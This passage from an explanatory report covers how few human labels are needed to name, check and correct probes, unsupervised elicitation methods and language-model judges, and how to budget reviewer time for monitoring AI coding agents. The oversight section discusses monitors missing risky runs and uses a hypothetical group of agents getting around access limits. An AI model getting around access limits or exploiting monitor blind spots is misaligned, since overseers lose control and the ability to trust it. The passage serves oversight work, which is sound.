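On Llama 3.3 70B, almost every earlier probe ranked the obedient false answers above the disobedient true ones, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The single-pair probe of MacDiarmid and colleagues scored 0.046. The one exception scored 0.956 on this test but 0.000 on another.

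Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple true and false facts, and added questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer, so that the false answer was the obedient one. The new probe scored 1.000 on the formatting test, compared with 0.105 for the closest earlier probe, which was trained on similar facts without such questions.

That result is unsurprising, since the researchers had designed the training data to separate truth from obedience. A better test used system prompts that assigned the model a character, such as a committed flat-earther, followed by either a true or a false answer. On this test, the AUROC rose from 0.885 to 0.976, although the training data contained no such characters. The new probe's training data also included a third topic, so the conflicting examples may not explain the whole improvement.

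### Methods that find the most prominent feature

A method that uses no labels has no examples to rule out a rival meaning, so it tends to find the feature that stands out most in the activations. Contrast-consistent search, for instance, looks for a direction that gives opposite answers to the two halves of each question pair, but truth is only one of the features that do this.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can fit the method's objective perfectly. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "No" statement 0 whenever the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse whenever the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

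They also prove that, with a symmetrical version of the loss, reversing a probe's answers on any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged. N questions therefore allow 2ᴺ patterns of answers, compared with two under the symmetry described earlier, which reversed every answer at once. A linear probe can't produce most of these patterns, so what it learns depends on which features the model represents prominently.

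Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Using activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the unsupervised methods did no better than guessing at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the contrast-consistent probes instead separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts perfectly.

When Farquhar and colleagues instead added the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted Alice's opinion. They note that the probes might have followed the opinion itself, or only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in it matched the one at the end of the prompt. The two coincide on every example, so the experiment can't distinguish them.

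In an accompanying forum post, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues said they were over 95 per cent confident that contrast-consistent search would not be directly useful for alignment. They were 70 per cent confident that the same was true of the wider family of unsupervised methods based on consistency.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) found a partial remedy in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. "Banana" appears in both halves of a pair, so it should cancel out when a probe compares them. But a model may also represent combinations such as "positive, followed by banana", which do not cancel. Cluster-Norm averages the two halves of each pair, which keeps the distracting word and should remove most information about the right answer. It clusters these averages, then subtracts each cluster's mean activations separately for the two kinds of statement.

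On Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search from 53 to 77 per cent with random words, and from 56 to 77 per cent with Alice's opinion. For the simpler method based on the main axis of differences, accuracy rose from 51 to 81 per cent with random words but only from 68 to 69 per cent with Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues also found a weaker distracting effect than Farquhar and colleagues had, and couldn't reproduce one of their experiments on three models. Laurito and colleagues say their method can't distinguish what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing.

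### Internal coherence maximisation

The strongest results for learning without labels come from internal coherence maximisation, a method described in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). It uses the model's understanding of a whole task to search for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that contain few contradictions.

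For each example, the program shows the model all the other examples with their current labels and records the log probability the model gives this example's label. It computes a score by adding up these values, multiplying the total by a constant and subtracting the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to one mathematics problem both labelled "true". The program typically starts with eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally accepts a change that lowers it, which helps it escape from a poor start.

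Wen and colleagues then trained models on the labels the search had found. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of these models, models trained on existing labels, and contrast-consistent search.

| Task | Coherence method | Existing labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to mathematics problems | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Recognising true answers to misleading questions | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
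| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Guessing which of two blog authors is male | 79.7 | 80.5 | not reported |

On the third task, the method did better than the existing labels, which were single judgements by human annotators. On the last task, people were right only about 60 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, a reward model scored it about as high as an assistant trained with high-quality human labels. It was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code.

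The method also avoids part of the sign problem, because the labels are words, and the model already associates "true" with correct answers. But the method works only when people want the meaning that the model would give the task by default. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and told the model only to judge which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the poems or the instructions reveals this preference. Human labels could reveal it. If "mentions the sun" were one of 1,000 listed possibilities, labels for ten pairs of poems would be enough to identify it, provided each label halved the remaining list.

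### Stress tests with competing features

These successes don't show what happens when another prominent meaning competes with the desired one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using several probes and a method similar to the coherence method that takes less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own answers back to it as examples. They also tested probes trained only on labels for the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers.

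In one test, a model had to choose which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. Adding to the prompt that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2, presumably because these features are less prominent. Cluster normalisation did not help appreciably when the prompt mentioned the professor.

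Asking clearly for the desired meaning was often not enough. On a set of political statements, all but one method followed each statement's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. The exception combined many axes of variation, but it did not do as well on a set of news comments.

Other tests used training data with few or no examples of one class. Most methods were poor at recognising malicious computer commands when at least 99 per cent of the training examples were safe. No method trained on this data had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons instead reached 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a smaller one. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report in *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety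 of unsupervised elicitation* that the relative of the coherence method treated every politically liberal answer as correct.

They also tried combining the two approaches, using unlabelled examples of the hard task to find candidate meanings and easy labelled examples to choose among them. One version trained a single probe on both kinds of data. Another used up to 256 directions together and gave more weight to those that did well on the easy task. A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 received about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5.

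These mixtures sometimes helped but were not reliable. One likely reason is that the easy examples contain no professor. A direction that follows only the professor's opinion should score about 0.5 on them and receive little weight. But a direction that follows both truth and the professor's opinion could score well. Unlike the easy examples, a labelled problem on which the professor is wrong could reveal that such a direction partly follows the professor.

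### A procedure for choosing labels

The experiments suggest spending the first labels on examples that separate the most plausible rival meanings:

1. List the meanings that would fit the existing labels, including superficial ones such as the length of an answer.
2. Find or write examples on which the desired meaning and its rivals disagree.
3. Label those examples first.
4. Keep some of them out of training.

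Suppose the desired meaning is "the statement is true" and the main rival is "the user agrees with it". One fact is enough to write all four combinations:

| User thinks the capital of Australia is | Statement | True? | User agrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | The capital is Canberra. | yes | yes |
| Sydney | The capital is Canberra. | yes | no |
| Sydney | The capital is Sydney. | no | yes |
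| Canberra | The capital is Sydney. | no | no |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the two meanings. If truth and agreement differ in 10 per cent of the company's records, a random sample of 20 will contain two such cases on average, and none 12 per cent of the time. Someone who instead writes 20 examples, five for each row, will have ten such cases.

Labeling examples like those in the middle rows is enough to choose between two finished probes. Training a new probe requires all four kinds of example. If every training example came from the middle rows, "the statement is true" would always match "the user disagrees", which would replace one aliasing problem with another.

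With 40 examples, ten of each kind, the company could train on 28 and hold out 12 for testing, including six on which the meanings disagree. A probe that followed the user's opinion would get all six wrong, and one that guessed at random would get all six right only once in 64 tries. The test examples should use different facts and wording from the training examples, or they will mainly test whether the probe has learned the template.

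One example can separate truth from several competing meanings. If the user thinks Australia's capital is Sydney, "The capital is not Sydney" is true, negated and contrary to the user's opinion, so it conflicts with both "the user agrees" and "the sentence is affirmative". A probe can still learn a blend of competing meanings, so the training set should also vary them separately. Written examples can also introduce new competing meanings. For example, if the writer always makes the true statements longer, length will predict truth.

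### Letting a program choose the examples

Active learning automates part of this procedure. The program tracks which candidate rules still fit the labels and requests a new label only where those rules disagree. Suppose it has ranked 1,000 messages by anger and must find where people would draw the line between calm and angry. If it starts in the middle and halves the remaining range with each label, ten error-free labels are enough. If the messages to label were chosen at random, it would take on the order of a hundred labels to locate the line to within about 1 per cent of the messages.

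The program may also need to write examples instead of choosing them from a collection. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, compares the two methods for linear boundaries and error-free labels. In the hardest cases, the number of labels needed to reach an error rate of ε grows at least in proportion to 1/ε when the program can only choose from a collection, but about in proportion to log(1/ε) when it can write its own examples. For an error rate of 1 per cent, 1/ε is 100 and log₂(1/ε) is about 7, though constant factors change both label counts. Under milder conditions, a large enough collection of unlabelled examples nearly removes the difference, but the collection needed can be enormous.

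A company could train several probes on different prompts or layers and label the cases on which they disagree. Jayabahu's refitted and frozen probes agreed on the ally trials, but their disagreement on rival trials would have shown which trials to label. This method can't help if all the probes have learned the same wrong meaning, because they will then agree on everything.

### Why the list of rivals is never complete

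Labelling 20 of 1,000 messages leaves 2⁹⁸⁰ ways to divide the other 980 into two classes. Most are too arbitrary for any probe to learn, but nobody knows exactly which ones a probe can easily learn from a given model. Burns has suggested that few features in a language model would behave like truth, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet.

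Testing for known rival meanings can also miss unknown ones. In the study by von Klinski and colleagues, one earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests for known rivals on Gemma 4 31B. But its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers both followed a prompt such as the flat-earther's. The researchers conclude that there are probably rivals they haven't identified.

The meaning "what people believe" is especially hard to rule out, because people supply the labels. It differs from the truth only on examples where people are wrong, and they will mislabel those examples. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, warn that methods without labels may also fail where prominent and consistent human beliefs are wrong. Experts can label some common misconceptions correctly, which separates the truth from popular belief.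 Separating the truth from what experts believe would require examples on which the experts are wrong, and they can't yet identify those.

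## Checking that the assigned meaning is right

A probe can match every label that people used to choose it and still be wrong on new examples. Suppose a company tests 1,000 probes on ten labelled examples, and each probe assigns one of two labels at random. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten, so the chance that at least one does is about 62 per cent. If the company keeps that probe and tests it on ten new labelled examples, the probe will almost certainly get at least one wrong.

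The labelled examples are also unrepresentative. People name a group by looking at a typical message, and they choose between rival meanings by looking at unusual messages, such as true statements that the user rejects. The error rate on either kind of message may differ greatly from the rate on the messages the system will handle, so a check needs new labels on a random sample of those.

Checking that a category's name is right usually takes more human labels than choosing the name. When each label agrees with the right name 95 per cent of the time, three labels are enough to choose between two names with 99 per cent confidence, because the two names would lead to opposite labels. Error rates of 5 per cent and 1 per cent differ by only four messages in a hundred, so telling them apart takes a much larger sample.

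### How many correct cases are enough

An error is a kind of rare category, so the earlier formula for finding one applies here. To support a claim that the error rate is below p with 95 per cent confidence, a program must get n random messages all right, where (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05, or

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

That is 59 correct cases for p = 5 per cent and 299 for p = 1 per cent, with no errors.

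The confidence level describes how reliably the test rejects bad programs. A program with an error rate of 5 per cent or more would pass the 59-case version at most one time in twenty. Good programs also often fail, because one that is wrong 1 per cent of the time gets all 59 cases right only 55 per cent of the time.

A single error among 59 cases raises the upper limit on the error rate from 5 to 7.8 per cent, and one among 299 raises it from 1 to 1.6 per cent. A test that tolerates errors needs more cases:

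| Errors allowed | Cases for a rate below 5% | Cases for a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The company has to choose a row before it starts. If it stops at 59 when there are no errors but continues to 93 after finding one, a program with a 5 per cent error rate passes 7.5 per cent of the time.

### When positives are rare

A low error rate means little if the cases that matter are rare. In a pilot with 54 items, *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) compared a small model's judgements of safety risk with the author's labels. The model's judgements matched 72 per cent of the labels, but it identified none of the 11 risky items. Calling every item safe would have matched 80 per cent.

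The zero-error rule can also apply to positives alone. Showing that a probe misses fewer than 5 per cent of threats requires it to catch all 59 threats in a random sample of threats. If 1 per cent of messages are threats, finding 59 by random sampling takes about 5,900 labels.

Sampling by score finds positives faster, but the results then need weighting. Suppose the probe flags the 200 highest-scoring of 10,000 messages. A clerk labels 100 flagged messages and finds 60 threats, then labels 100 of the other 9,800 and finds one. Scaled up, that is an estimated 120 threats among the flagged messages and 98 among the rest, so the probe catches only about 55 per cent of threats. Without weighting, the estimate would be 60 out of 61, or about 98 per cent. Even if the clerk had found no threats in the second sample, there could still be up to about 290 among the unflagged messages, at 95 per cent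 confidence.

Labelling only the responses with uncertain scores would miss confident mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports ten "confident misses", harmful responses that an automatic safety judge had confidently rated harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine. Among responses with uncertain scores, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of nine harmful ones. A second model is therefore a poor substitute for human labels on the confident cases.

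### Correcting a large set of machine judgements

If a company wants to know how often something happens, and not which individual judgements are wrong, it can combine a few human labels with many machine judgements. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the machine's average error from the labelled sample and subtract it. For a judge f that has rated N unlabelled items, and a random sample of n items with human labels Y, the estimate of the average human label is

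(1/N) Σ f(unlabelled item) + (1/n) Σ (Y − f(labelled item)).

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 × √(v/n + w/N) on either side of the estimate, where v is the variance of Y − f and w is the variance of the judge's ratings. When N is large, the width depends mostly on v, which is small if the judge is usually right or makes a nearly constant error.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) provides realistic numbers. People labelled 200 model responses and called 112 of them unsafe. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 93 per cent, but 13 of its 14 errors were unsafe responses that it called safe. It therefore called only 100 unsafe, and the correction is (13 − 1)/200, or 6 percentage points. Suppose the 200 were a random sample, and the judge called 49 per cent of 10,000 other responses unsafe:

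| Method | Estimated share unsafe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 49% | 48–50% |
| 200 human labels alone | 56% | 49–63% |
| Both | 55% | 51–59% |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest, but it doesn't account for the judge's bias. Without the judge, it would take about 690 human labels to get an interval as narrow as the combined one.

High agreement does not rule out a large bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that 93 per cent agreement allows a bias of up to 7 points in either direction, and here the bias was 6 points. State-of-the-art models often differ by only a few points, so an uncorrected judge can rank them in the wrong order.

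A poor judge can make the combined estimate worse than one based on the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight λ, chosen from the data. Setting λ = 1 gives the estimate above, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels.

The method also requires that the judge was not trained on the labelled sample, because its errors on that sample would otherwise be unusually small. When labels are too scarce to set some aside, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) divides them into parts and corrects each trained model with the part left out of its training.

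An older correction uses the judge's accuracy on unsafe and safe responses separately. In the example, the judge recognised 99 of 112 unsafe responses (88.4 per cent) and 87 of 88 safe ones (98.9 per cent). If it calls a share p unsafe, the corrected share is (p + 0.989 − 1)/(0.884 + 0.989 − 1), which is again about 55 per cent for p = 0.49. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this method has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference when both samples are large and come from the same population.

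### Choosing which judgements to check

People can save more labels by checking a judge mainly where it is likely to be wrong. In active statistical inference, which Zrnic and Candès (2024) introduced in a paper of that name, item i receives a human label with probability πᵢ, which is higher when the model is less certain. The estimate is the average over all items of

f(Xᵢ) + (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) × ξᵢ/πᵢ,

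where ξᵢ is 1 if a person labels the item and 0 otherwise. An error that had a 4 per cent chance of being checked counts 25 times, to stand for similar errors that nobody checked.

Suppose a judge has rated 10,000 replies. It missed 200 unsafe replies among the 1,000 it was unsure about, and 90 among the other 9,000. If 400 labels are spread evenly across all the replies, the estimated number of misses has a standard error of about 83. Labelling 13 per cent of the unsure replies and 3 per cent of the others also takes 400 labels, but reduces the standard error to 65. Reaching that standard error with evenly spread labels would take about 640.

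The company must know each reply's probability of being picked for labelling, and that probability can't be zero for any reply the judge may have got wrong. If the company labelled only the unsure replies, even all of them, its estimate would be too low by 90 on average because it would never find the other 90 misses. If clerks pick replies that look interesting, the company doesn't know the probabilities, so it can't calculate the weights.

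Very small probabilities cause trouble too, because an error with a 0.1 per cent chance of being checked counts 1,000 times if someone checks it. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the uncertainty-based probabilities with an equal chance for every item. In a survey about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messaging after the 2020 election, their method needed over 85 per cent fewer answers for Biden and over 70 per cent fewer for Trump than a random sample without a model. It needed about 25 per cent fewer answers than prediction-powered inference on a random sample.

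When a model has been trained on only ten answers, using its uncertainty to choose which items to label could do worse than choosing at random. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses this weakness by learning a smooth rule that turns noisy uncertainty scores into probabilities.

### Labels saved with language-model judges

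The saving depends on R², the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and people's. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning a study. To match the precision of n* human reviews using a judge that rates N items, people need to review a random subset of about

n = N(1 − R²)/(N/n* − R²)

of them. With R² = 0.7 and 2,000 judge ratings, 65 human reviews match 200. More judge ratings would help little, because n cannot fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. The formula needs a value for R² in advance, and estimating it takes a pilot study with its own human labels.

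Savings on real tasks have mostly been smaller. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) tested a frontier model on 568 conversations that experts had labelled as risky or safe. The model called about 65.5 per cent risky, against 52.5 per cent for the experts. Correcting the model's estimate with 100 expert labels produced intervals that contained the true rate about as often as they should. The model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.59 with the experts' labels, so by the standard variance formula, combining them with the 100 expert labels gave about the same precision as 140 expert labels alone. Even unlimited ratings from the model could save at most 35 per cent of the expert labels.

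In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) measured how many of the top four search results were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's ratings for 60,000 queries to human labels for 30 queries lowered the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as labelling 18 more queries would have. The ratings cost $946. Rating only 3,000 queries gave nearly the same precision and would have cost about $47 at the same price per query.

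Active methods have saved more in some tests. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) reports over 25 per cent fewer human annotations in studies of politeness, stance and bias in text. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues needed only about 40 per cent of the usual budget to compare two chatbots, but the expensive ratings came from another language model, so the test saved no human labels. On a question-answering task with human labels, choosing items by uncertainty was only slightly better than choosing them at random.

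Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no scores, no unbiased correction can save more than half the human labels if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when state-of-the-art models judged much weaker ones. A judge therefore saves the fewest labels when evaluating the newest models, which people most need to check.

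### When a check expires

A check applies only to the messages and the model version that people sampled. Suppose the judge from the safety example keeps its two error rates, but next month only 10 per cent of responses are unsafe. It will flag 9.9 per cent of all responses, and adding last month's correction of 6 points would give 15.9 per cent. The formula based on the error rates would still give 10 per cent. If the error rates have changed as well, both methods need new labels.

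Changing a judge's prompt can have a larger effect. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) used the same set of answers to questions about videos throughout and varied only the balance of "yes" and "no" examples in the judge's prompt. A prompt with too many "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points.

Unfamiliar wording can also weaken the information that a probe reads. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements from four data sets by negating them, changing their word order, translating them into French and Spanish, or adding typos and stray punctuation. They trained over 2,000 probes on ten models. They measured how unfamiliar the text was by its perplexity, which is higher when the words are harder for a model to predict.

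On simple facts, three methods for telling true statements from false ones each had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC fell as perplexity rose, with regression slopes of −0.43 for a linear probe, −0.46 for a nonlinear probe and −0.64 for asking the model directly. The slope for nonlinear probes ranged from −0.07 with Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 with Llama 3.1 70B. On exam questions, the AUROC fell about as fast for the questions the 8B model could answer correctly as for the whole set.

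Haller and colleagues refitted the probes to each altered version instead of using frozen ones. The decline therefore came from the activations, and new labels of the same kind would not fully reverse it. Many of the alterations were artificial, so the slopes don't predict how much a probe would lose on ordinary messages.

Perplexity can signal problems without labels, but it misses some changes. Translation lowered the AUROC without measurably raising perplexity. Negation affected neither perplexity nor the nonlinear probe's AUROC, although the direction that Vicidomini fitted to affirmative statements reversed on negated ones. A company should therefore collect new checking labels when messages arrive in a new language, form or subject, even if perplexity looks normal. It should also collect them whenever it changes the model, the probe, the judge or the judge's prompt. A new model version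 may represent the same messages differently, so a probe's results on the old version don't show that it works on the new one.

Some changes happen gradually, so the company also needs to take regular samples. If it tests 52 weekly samples separately, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Merad and colleagues use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals wide enough to keep the total chance of a false alarm at about 5 per cent, however many weeks the checks continue. Each week's sample still needs enough human labels for its estimate to be roughly normally distributed. Merad and colleagues suggest at least about 50 labels for the simple prediction-powered estimate.

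## Dividing a human labelling budget in AI oversight

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as searching files, running commands and editing code. Each run leaves a transcript, and a large company collects far more transcripts than its staff can read. Tarre (2026) describes one response in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, where another language model reads the transcripts and sends suspicious ones to people. Ellis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that this monitor analysed tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts that required human review. Reviewers who read only alerts can correct false alarms, but they never see the risky runs that the monitor failed to flag.

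The calculations in earlier sections suggest an order for spending the reviewers' time:

1. Group the transcripts without human labels.
2. Label a few transcripts in each group to name it.
3. In groups that matter for safety, label transcripts on which the name and its most plausible rivals disagree.
4. Label a new random sample from those groups to measure how often the name is wrong.
5. Check again whenever the agents, their tasks or the monitor change.

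### A worked budget

Suppose a monitor has sorted 200,000 transcripts into 12 groups. The smallest group has 1,000 transcripts, or 0.5 per cent of the total, and contains runs in which an agent got around an access limit. Staff who labelled transcripts at random would need about 598 labels for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example from this group, and about 1,830 for the same chance of seeing at least five. If they sampled from the group itself, they would need only five labels to see five examples.

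If each label matches the group's right name 95 per cent of the time, the majority of five labels is wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time. Naming 12 groups this way takes 60 labels, with about a 1.4 per cent chance that at least one name is wrong. Three labels per group would need 24 fewer labels but raise that chance to about 8 per cent.

Four of the groups matter for safety. The smallest might mean "the agent got around a limit", but a dangerous rival meaning is "the agent ran into a limit". A labelled transcript in which an agent was refused access, stopped and reported the problem would distinguish the two. Using five such cases for each of four rival meanings requires 20 labels per group, or 80 in total.

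Finally, staff label 59 randomly chosen transcripts from each of the four groups. If they find no errors in a group, they can be 95 per cent confident that less than 5 per cent of it is misfiled.

| Step | Labels |
|---|---|
| Naming 12 groups, 5 labels each | 60 |
| Separating rivals in 4 groups, 20 labels each | 80 |
| Checking 4 groups, 59 labels each | 236 |
| Total | 376 |

At ten minutes per transcript, this takes about 63 hours, while reading every transcript would take over 33,000. Naming accounts for only 16 per cent of the labels.

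A group that is 95 per cent pure is easy to name but would almost always fail the check. Even if all four groups were 99 per cent pure, all four would pass together only 9 per cent of the time. Allowing two errors in 124 cases per group would let a 99 per cent pure group pass 87 per cent of the time, but would raise the total budget to 636 labels.

The budget also leaves out dangerous transcripts that the monitor has filed in the other eight groups. Suppose those groups hold 190,000 transcripts. If staff label 299 of them at random and find nothing dangerous, the groups could still contain up to about 1,900 dangerous ones. Reducing that limit to 190 would take 2,995 labels, eight times the whole budget.

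### What moves the total

The number of naming labels depends on how many groups there are and how often a label matches the right name. These counts keep the total chance of a wrong name below 2 per cent:

| Labels that match the right name | 12 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 700 |
| 90% | 108 | 1,300 |
| 80% | 228 | 2,900 |

If labels match only 80 per cent of the time because the groups are mixed, improving the groups would help more than collecting more labels, since mixed groups would almost never pass the check. If the labellers are inconsistent, several people can judge each transcript. *Minority Reports* (2025) predicts whether a labeller will disagree with the eventual majority and uses the prediction to decide which repeat judgements to skip. In simulations on image labels, this removed 35 per cent of the repeats and kept an F1 score of 0.997. The score compares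 the results with the original majority vote, so any mistakes the majority made would remain.

Safety-relevant groups have the largest effect on the total number of labels. An additional ordinary group needs about five labels, but a safety-relevant one needs 84. Treating all 12 groups as safety-relevant would raise the total to 1,008. Keeping four safety-relevant groups but lowering the acceptable error rate from 5 to 1 per cent would raise it to 1,336.

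All these totals hold only if the rare behaviour already has its own group. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool meant to make such behaviour visible. The tool splits agent runs into single actions, summarises each one without the details of the task, and highlights actions that are unusually common in one set of runs compared with others. A person then decides whether the highlighted actions are a problem. In three tests, reviewers reached a confirmed problem within the first four actions, with 6 to 23 times less effort than random sampling. But a behaviour equally common in every set of runs would not stand out.

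If no group isolates the behaviour, people can search for it in rounds, using the labels from each round to guide the next. *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (2026) tests such searches with ten labels per round for up to 25 rounds, a maximum of 250 labels. It measures how much of the category's variety the search finds, because many near-identical examples would be of little use. The tests use existing labels instead of a live user.

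Repeated checks soon need more labels than the first round. If the company changes its agents three times in a year and only the checks need repeating, the year's total is 1,084 labels, or 1,504 if the transcripts need new groups each time. Estimating an error rate continuously takes even more labels. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) measures how often an AI judge agrees with people, choosing items for human review as it goes and allowing reviewers to stop at any time. It needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative.

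### Quality and quantity

So far, every label has had the same price and quality. In practice, a company may have to choose between a few expert labels and many cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using several sets of yes-or-no questions. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label, supplied by a small language model, at $0.10, in an invented currency. A larger model, Llama-3 8B, trained first on weak labels and then on correct ones.

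The best split depended on the budget:

- up to $64, only weak labels
- from $256 to $512, a mixture
- from $1,024, only correct labels

When the budget is very small, ten weak labels improve the model more than one correct label. Once the model has learned most of what it can from weak labels, correct labels are a better use of the money. With a large enough budget, correct labels can train the model without any weak ones.

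In a comparison on three of the data sets, the best accuracy with $257 was 77 per cent, reached when about 90 per cent of the labels were weak. Weak labels were so cheap that this mix split the money roughly equally between the two kinds. With $1,025, the best accuracy was 82 per cent, reached when 30 per cent of the labels were weak, which took only about 4 per cent of the money.

Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On exam questions, about ten were enough for GPT-4o-mini to reach 92 per cent accuracy, so weak labels did not help it at any budget tested. The budgets exclude the 8,000 correct labels used to train the small model. Excluding them is reasonable if the small model stands in for cheap, unreliable people, but a company that trained such a model would have to pay for those labels. Mallen and Belrose did not test methods meant to reach over 99 per cent accuracy, which may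 be necessary when the behaviour being judged is dangerous.

Language models have since made weak labels far cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. GPT-5.2 supplied 24,774 training labels for $28, while crowd workers supplied 3,800 for $316. Three of the four classifiers had F1 scores 0.024 to 0.045 higher when trained on the AI labels, and the fourth scored 0.022 lower.

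However, classifiers trained on the AI labels were more confident when they were wrong. Between 11 and 30 per cent of their errors had a confidence above 90 per cent, compared with 2 to 14 per cent for classifiers trained on human labels. People who reviewed only uncertain cases would therefore miss more errors. The comparison also needed about 4,350 human judgements for evaluation, with three or six people judging each of 1,200 comments. This was more than the 3,800 judgements used for training.

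More AI labels don't always make up for their lower quality. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), human labels gave F1 scores 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than the same number of AI labels. Using 7.6 times as many AI labels reduced the difference to between 1.1 and 2.3 points.

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes Google's work on unsafe advertisements. Google grouped advertisements by the labels a language model had given them, then asked experts about pairs that were very similar but had different labels. After training on 250 to 450 expert-labelled examples, a model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with experts more than it did after training on about 100,000 crowd labels. Its kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier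 task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder one. A model with 1.8 billion parameters barely improved.

Better labels may explain only part of the gain, because the expert set also contained more informative examples. About 40 per cent of its examples were positive, compared with 5 per cent of the crowd set. Krause and Chang found that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the kappa between experts was above 0.8. That level of agreement may be hard to reach for ambiguous agent behaviour.

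A company could therefore use cheap AI labels to train its monitor and save its experts for naming categories, conflict cases and checks. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats a similar division as an optimisation problem. It gives each item a probability of receiving each of three treatments, one of which is free, and keeps the expected cost within the budget.

### Targeted human feedback in preference training

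Companies also need human labels to train assistants. Typically, people choose the better of two replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model learns to write replies that score well. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried to get the same result with people judging only a small share of the pairs.

In this method, GPT-4o first labels every pair. A reward model trains on those labels, and the program ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support the label. It keeps the labels with the most support, reverses those the scores contradict most strongly, and sends the next most doubtful pairs to people. A new reward model then trains on the best-supported AI labels and the human labels, which are repeated to give them more weight. The whole process repeats several times.

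On HH-RLHF, a collection of judgements about helpful and harmless replies, human labels for 6 per cent of the pairs raised accuracy from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent. On TL;DR, a collection of summaries, 7 per cent raised it from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent. Xu and colleagues then trained language models on the resulting labels and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred their replies to those of a model without preference training:

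| Training labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
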